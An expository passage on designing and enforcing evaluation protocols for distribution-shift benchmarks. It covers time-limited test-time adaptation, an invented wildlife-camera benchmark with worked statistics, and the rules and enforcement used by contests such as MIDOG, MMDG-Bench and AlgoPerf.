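In the usual test, the next batch arrives only when the model has finished adapting to the last one, so a slow method pays no penalty. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, replaced this with a stream that runs at constant speed:

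1. A new batch arrives at fixed intervals, each as long as the unadapted network needs to classify one batch.
2. If the adaptation method is free, it adapts to the batch and predicts its labels.
3. While the method is busy, the most recently adapted version of the network classifies new batches without learning from them.

A method that needs $k$ intervals per batch therefore adapts to only one batch in $k$. The average $k$ was 3 for TENT, 54 for MEMO and 810 for DDA, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture. Each corruption in ImageNet-C has about 780 batches of 64 images, so DDA adapts to only the first.

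The table gives error rates on the most severe version of ImageNet-C. AdaBN only replaces the batch statistics, and SHOT makes each prediction more confident while keeping the predicted classes varied.

| Method | No time limit | Constant-speed stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| AdaBN | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| TENT | 57.3% | 61.6% |
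| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |

SAR drops behind TENT and SHOT, while EATA keeps its lead because it quickly selects which images to skip. The ranking also depends on stream speed. In a comparison of five methods, SAR was second when batches arrived at an eighth of full speed or slower, and second to last at half speed or faster, while SHOT rose from last to second as the stream sped up.

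Adapting to fewer batches can even help. When Alfarra and colleagues ran all the corruptions in sequence without a reset, TENT and SHOT overfitted to the early corruptions if they had time to adapt to every batch. With the time limit, they adapted less and did better on the later corruptions. A time limit can therefore hide a method's instability on long streams.

On four corruptions, tuning the learning rate affected TENT's error about as much as the time limit did. The limit raised the error by about 4 points at every learning rate tried, while quadrupling the learning rate under the limit lowered the error from 60.8% to 55.9%. The main comparison used each method's recommended settings, so some gaps between methods might shrink if each were tuned for the faster stream.

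### Tempora

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) criticise this protocol in *Tempora*. It ties the speed of the stream to the speed of the network, whereas a camera's frame rate does not depend on the software that reads it. It also assumes that a second copy of the model can classify the missed batches without using extra resources, which is often unrealistic on a small device. Finally, it counts time in whole intervals, so if batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds misses as many as one that takes 200.

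Tempora measures time in milliseconds, runs a single model and keeps the latest batch in memory until the next one arrives. It has three metrics. Discrete utility applies to streams with hard deadlines, such as a camera feed, and counts every missed batch as wrong. If the model serves a share $\alpha$ of the batches with average accuracy $\bar a_{\text{served}}$, then

$$U_{\text{discrete}} = \alpha\,\bar a_{\text{served}}$$

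Continuous utility applies when someone is waiting for an answer that loses value with time. For $N$ batches, let $a_i$ be the accuracy on batch $i$, $\lambda$ the time the unadapted network needs and $d_i$ the extra delay. Then

$$U_{\text{continuous}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i}{1 + d_i/(T-\lambda)}$$

A prediction loses half its value when the total wait reaches $T$. Amortised utility applies when only the total extra time matters, as on a drone with a limited battery. The model adapts to a share $\beta$ of the batches until the budget runs out, then stays frozen:

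$$U_{\text{amortised}} = \beta\,\bar a_{\text{adapt}} + (1-\beta)\,\bar a_{\text{frozen}}$$

Sreeram and colleagues ran more than 750 evaluations. The main 240 compare nine methods on each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions under each of 16 time constraints. Without a time limit, CMF was best on 10 of the 15 corruptions, and ETA, a version of EATA without its penalty against forgetting, was best on none. With time limits, ETA was best in 103 of the 240 evaluations and CMF in 29. CMF did worse than no adaptation in 79 of the 240.

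These totals depend on how many strict and lenient limits the designers included. Under discrete utility, the ranking without a time limit had an average correlation of −0.19 with the ranking on the fastest stream, but 0.97 with the ranking when batches arrived at a quarter of that speed. So a leaderboard without a time limit is a good guide when the stream is slow enough.

The continuous metric shows how the best method changes. On the graphics card used, the unadapted network needed about 40 milliseconds per batch, AdaBN 41, ETA 98 and CMF 160. The first and last rows of the table are measured averages over the 15 corruptions, and the two middle rows are calculated from the formula using average accuracies and times.

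| Wait that halves a prediction's value | AdaBN | ETA | CMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 28.4% | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| 200 ms | 31.5% | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| 1,000 ms | 31.7% | 45.6% | 43.7% |
| No limit | 31.7% | 48.4% | 49.1% |

The treatment of missed batches can matter as much as the deadline. On Alfarra and colleagues' stream, EATA's accuracy was 44.4% and AdaBN's was 31.5%. On Tempora's fastest stream, ETA was right on 45.6% of the images it served but served only 41.0% of the batches, so its discrete utility was 18.7%. AdaBN served nearly all the batches and had a discrete utility of 30.8%. The first comparison is more relevant to a user who can run two copies of the model, and the second to a user with one small device.

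With a budget of one second per corruption, most methods that update weights stopped adapting after about 20 of 781 batches. All but one of them then scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to stored batch statistics computed from too few batches. The exception, SHOT-IM, kept the statistics from the training data and scored 32.2%. A user could also go back to the original network, which scores 18.2%. A benchmark with a time budget therefore has to state which weights and statistics a model may use when the budget runs out.

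The evaluations used default hyperparameters and one random seed. Better tuning could change some rankings, but a method that serves 41% of the batches cannot exceed a discrete utility of 41%. Timings also depend on the hardware. When Sreeram and colleagues repeated the tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, different methods performed best, partly because methods that update weights run less efficiently on ordinary processors. A deadline in milliseconds is therefore well defined only if the benchmark also specifies the machine.

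## A complete specification, worked through with numbers

The table below fully specifies an invented benchmark in which a model names the animal in photographs from wildlife cameras. The benchmark is meant to estimate how well a model will do at newly installed cameras in a region where other cameras already run.

| Commitment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Shift axis | Camera location. Training and test photographs share the same region, years and 20 species |
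| Unit of separation | A site: all photographs from one camera and from any other camera within 1 km |
| Test domains | 40 sites, drawn at random from 280, with 400 labelled photographs each |
| Permitted data | 200 training sites and one pretrained network that the organisers supply. No other images, labelled or unlabelled |
| Selection rule | Highest mean accuracy over the 40 remaining sites, which may not serve as training data |
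| Search budget | 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method, including ERM, then five training runs with the chosen setting |
| Metric | Accuracy averaged over test sites, with the 10th percentile (the fourth-lowest site) reported beside it |
| Intervals | 95%, from resampling whole sites and comparing methods on the same photographs |
| ID baseline | Mixed-to-test: the organisers retrain ERM with 100 extra photographs from each test site in place of 4,000 training photographs |
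| Adaptation | None in the main ranking. A second ranking allows updates from earlier photographs at the same site, with a reset between sites |
| Time limit | One minute per site on a named graphics card. Unanswered photographs count as wrong |

A benchmark with a different purpose would need different entries in its specification. To test whether a model will still work at the same cameras in five years, for example, the designer would split the data by year and keep the sites the same.

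### Two methods and an unfinished draft

Suppose the designers had started with a draft that had only four test cameras and left the metric, adaptation and time limit open. Two methods, A and B, then produce these invented results:

| Test camera | Photographs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 400 | 78% | 73% |
| 3 | 400 | 76% | 72% |
| 4 | 40 | 50% | 70% |

The winner depends on how the designers complete the draft:

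| Rule | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average over photographs | 77.1% | 72.9% | A |
| Mean over cameras | 71.0% | 72.25% | B |
| Worst camera | 50.0% | 70.0% | B |
| Worst camera with at least 100 photographs | 76.0% | 72.0% | A |
| Mean over cameras, batch statistics allowed | 76.6% | 72.25% | A |
| Worst camera, batch statistics allowed | 72.5% | 70.0% | A |
| Mean over cameras, batch statistics and a deadline | 69.0% | 72.25% | B |

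The rows with batch statistics apply if A's network has batch normalization layers and B's does not. Recomputing the statistics on camera 4 raises A's accuracy there to 72.5% and changes nothing at the other cameras. A then leads on the pooled average, the mean and the worst camera, though on the worst camera it leads by only one photograph (29 correct against 28). The last row applies if adapting makes A miss the deadline for a tenth of the photographs at every camera.

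B's wins on the mean and the worst camera, when neither method adapts, depend entirely on camera 4. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the 20-point gap there has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{40}} = 0.107$$

or about 11 points, which gives a 95% interval from −1 to 41 points. But both methods classify the same 40 photographs, so their mistakes may well overlap. If B gets all 20 of A's correct photographs right and eight more, the standard error falls to 6 points and the gap is unlikely to be chance. If A is right on 12 photographs that B gets wrong, and B on 20 that A gets wrong, it rises to 14 points. The two accuracies are the same in every case, so a benchmark has to keep the predictions for each photograph to calculate the right interval.

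Even that interval applies only to camera 4, whereas the ecologist wants to know about new cameras. A's lead over B at the four cameras is 6, 5, 4 and −20 points, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If the designers drew the cameras at random, B's mean lead of 1.25 points has a standard error of 12.5 / √4 = 6.3 points. With the same spread over the 40 sites in the full specification, the standard error would be 2.0 points, which is small enough to detect a lead of 5 points but not one of 1.25.

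Pooling also hides weak domains in real contests. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling et al., 2026) describes MIDOG 2025, a contest to find dividing cells in images of 12 tumour types from people, dogs and cats. The main score was an F1 calculated from pooled counts, so tumours with many dividing cells had more influence. The test set had 657 dividing cells for a cat lymphoma and 36 for a human brain tumour. *Team Westwood Solution for MIDOG 2025 Challenge* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a pooled F1 of 0.697 for the team's entry, but scores for individual tumour types from 0.39 to 0.80. The plain average over the 12 types is 0.637.

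### A real protocol: MMDG-Bench

Multimodal domain generalization concerns models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that inconsistent evaluation explained some of the reported gains. They built MMDG-Bench, which compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets, and trained 7,402 networks.

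An appendix lists what the protocol controls. For each dataset, all methods use the same data splits, pretrained networks, optimiser, batch size and training budget. Dong and colleagues try each method with its default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, choose one setting by validation on the training domains, and average the results over three random seeds. They also name the shift in each dataset and train an "Oracle" on the test domain's data as a reference. The list omits test-time adaptation and any limit on prediction time.

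The table gives the main results. The models use video and sound for the two action-recognition datasets, vibration and sound for the motors, and video, sound and text for sentiment.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon characters (HAC) | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Actions in a new kitchen (EPIC-Kitchens) | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
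| Motor faults at a new speed (HUST Motor) | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. That fits the HAC and sentiment results well. On HAC, the 2.0-point lead has a standard error of about 1.2 points, judging by the variation between seeds. But the gains of 5.1 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 8.3 on HUST Motor are not marginal. They also find that no method wins everywhere, and the evidence for this is stronger. MBCD came first on EPIC-Kitchens and last on HUST Motor, where it scored slightly below ERM.

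In the appendix, Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that ten random trials may miss a method's best settings and that the shared networks may suit some methods better than others. They argue that these limits apply equally to every method, including ERM, and so cannot have produced the small gains. This is doubtful because, as in DomainBed, some methods have more to tune. The paper's list of searched hyperparameters has none for ERM but five each for JAT and NEL. Including the default settings reduces but does not remove this problem.

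The choice of shared network also affects the results. When Dong and colleagues repeated the test with transformer networks for ERM and four specialised methods, MOOSA fell from first place on HAC to below ERM (73.8% against 74.7%). On EPIC-Kitchens, the best method's lead over ERM shrank from 5.1 to 0.7 points. Giving every method the same network makes the comparison fairer, but the winner may still depend on which network the designers chose.

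Training on more domains helped more than changing the method. ERM gained 8.5 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 7.4 on HAC when trained on two domains instead of one. Dong and colleagues recommend adding a diverse source domain before looking for a better algorithm. However, adding a domain also adds training examples, and they did not separate the two effects. They also cite a 27.3-point gain on HUST Motor as evidence for the benefit of adding one domain, but that gain comes from training on three domains instead of one.

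### The cost of strict rules

A fixed network makes training methods easier to compare but can exclude the most useful model. Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP without training it on any of the benchmark's data. Its largest version scored 91.1% on HAC, 20 points above the best trained method, but only 33.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, far below ERM. CLIP had probably seen animals and cartoons in its own training, but someone who only needs to classify such clips would still choose it.

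Strict rules on labels have a similar drawback. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) tests models on networks, such as those linking authors who have worked together. OGB's *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* allow entrants to use validation labels to tune hyperparameters but not as model input. The organisers acknowledge that this is a poor way to evaluate some advanced methods, including those that use validation labels to learn how to extrapolate, and encourage researchers to set up separate protocols for them. The one exception is a task that predicts a given year's collaborations from all earlier ones, where models may also train on the validation labels once the hyperparameters are fixed.

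Separate leaderboard tracks allow a benchmark to keep a strict comparison while still accepting other methods. MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, has two divisions. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the Closed division must use the same model as the reference implementation, while those in the Open division may use a different one. MillionTrees similarly separates standard and non-standard submissions. Tracks work only if people keep their results apart, so MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require any comparison between divisions to state clearly that the divisions differ.

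In AlgoPerf, a contest for faster ways of training neural networks, the ranking of methods depended on the track. AlgoPerf does not test distribution shift, but its tracks differ in search budget, which every distribution-shift benchmark also has to set. In the external-tuning track, each method gets five hyperparameter settings per task, and the fastest successful run counts. In the self-tuning track, any time spent on tuning counts as training time. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that a different method won each track. They also tested the self-tuning winner under the external-tuning rules and found that it would have come eighth. The external-tuning winner suits a laboratory that has the compute for several runs at once, and the self-tuning winner suits one that has the compute for only one.

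A track's rules settle only the choices they cover. In AlgoPerf, a method that just misses the target accuracy on a task gets no credit for that task. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) rescored a newer self-tuning leaderboard with easier targets. A version of the optimiser Muon rose from sixth place to first when every target was relaxed by 12%.

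More tracks also leave fewer entries in each, which makes first place easier to win and less informative. The invented camera benchmark therefore has only two tracks, one for frozen models and one for models that adapt. A third, open to any pretrained network, would be worth adding if enough entrants wanted to use models such as CLIP.

### Enforceable and declared rules

A benchmark can enforce a rule if the organisers control what the rule restricts. Otherwise, it has to rely on what entrants declare.

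MIDOG 2025 used both kinds of rule. Teams submitted their programs as containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and the organisers ran these on hidden images. Only three organisers had access to the test images and labels. MIDOG 2025's *Challenge Phases & Rules* barred internet access during the test and allowed one final submission per team. Teams therefore could not train on the test images, look up answers or resubmit until they got a lucky score.

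Teams could submit once a day to a separate preliminary set, but it contained different tumour types, and the organisers discouraged tuning on it. Xu et al.'s entry scored below the organisers' baseline on the preliminary set (an F1 of 0.745 against 0.767) but above it on the final set (0.697 against 0.688). A team that relied on the preliminary result might therefore have dropped the better model.

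MIDOG 2025 also banned private training data. The organisers could not enforce this in the same way, because a container holds a trained network but not necessarily the images used to train it. After the contest, Aubreville and colleagues checked some other claims by comparing the code of most entries, with the teams' permission, against the written descriptions. They also switched off parts of the programs to measure their effect. Combining several models raised F1 by 1.5 points on average, while averaging predictions over altered copies of each image made no meaningful difference.

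Containers also let organizers enforce time limits. TopAneu-26, another contest on the same platform, stops any container that takes more than 12 minutes on a case and counts it as failed.

Organisers must trust entrants much more when test labels are public. Under the *Leaderboard Guidelines* of RelBench, a benchmark on relational databases, entrants calculate and submit their own test scores, and the organisers then check that the model is valid. This check may catch mistakes, but it cannot show how many models an entrant tried on the test set before choosing one. Similarly, the prediction files that MillionTrees collects do not show whether an entrant broke the benchmark's rule against retraining on the validation data. OGB's test labels are public, but its organisers are working on datasets with hidden test sets.

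In the camera benchmark, organisers can enforce the split, the metric, the ban on adaptation and the time limit if they keep the test photographs and run the containers themselves. If entrants submit only trained models, the organisers have to trust them to follow the ban on outside images, the selection rule and the search budget.

The organisers could enforce the selection rule and the search budget by asking for training code and running the search themselves. This would also make it harder for entrants to use outside data secretly. AlgoPerf's organisers do this. For the 2025 contest, Kasimbeg and colleagues needed about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics cards to score 18 submissions. The camera benchmark would need 25 training runs per entry, 20 for the search and five for the final result. If each run took four hours on one graphics card, 30 entries would take 3,000 hours.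 Organisers without that much computing time could rerun only the leading entries and mark the others as unverified.
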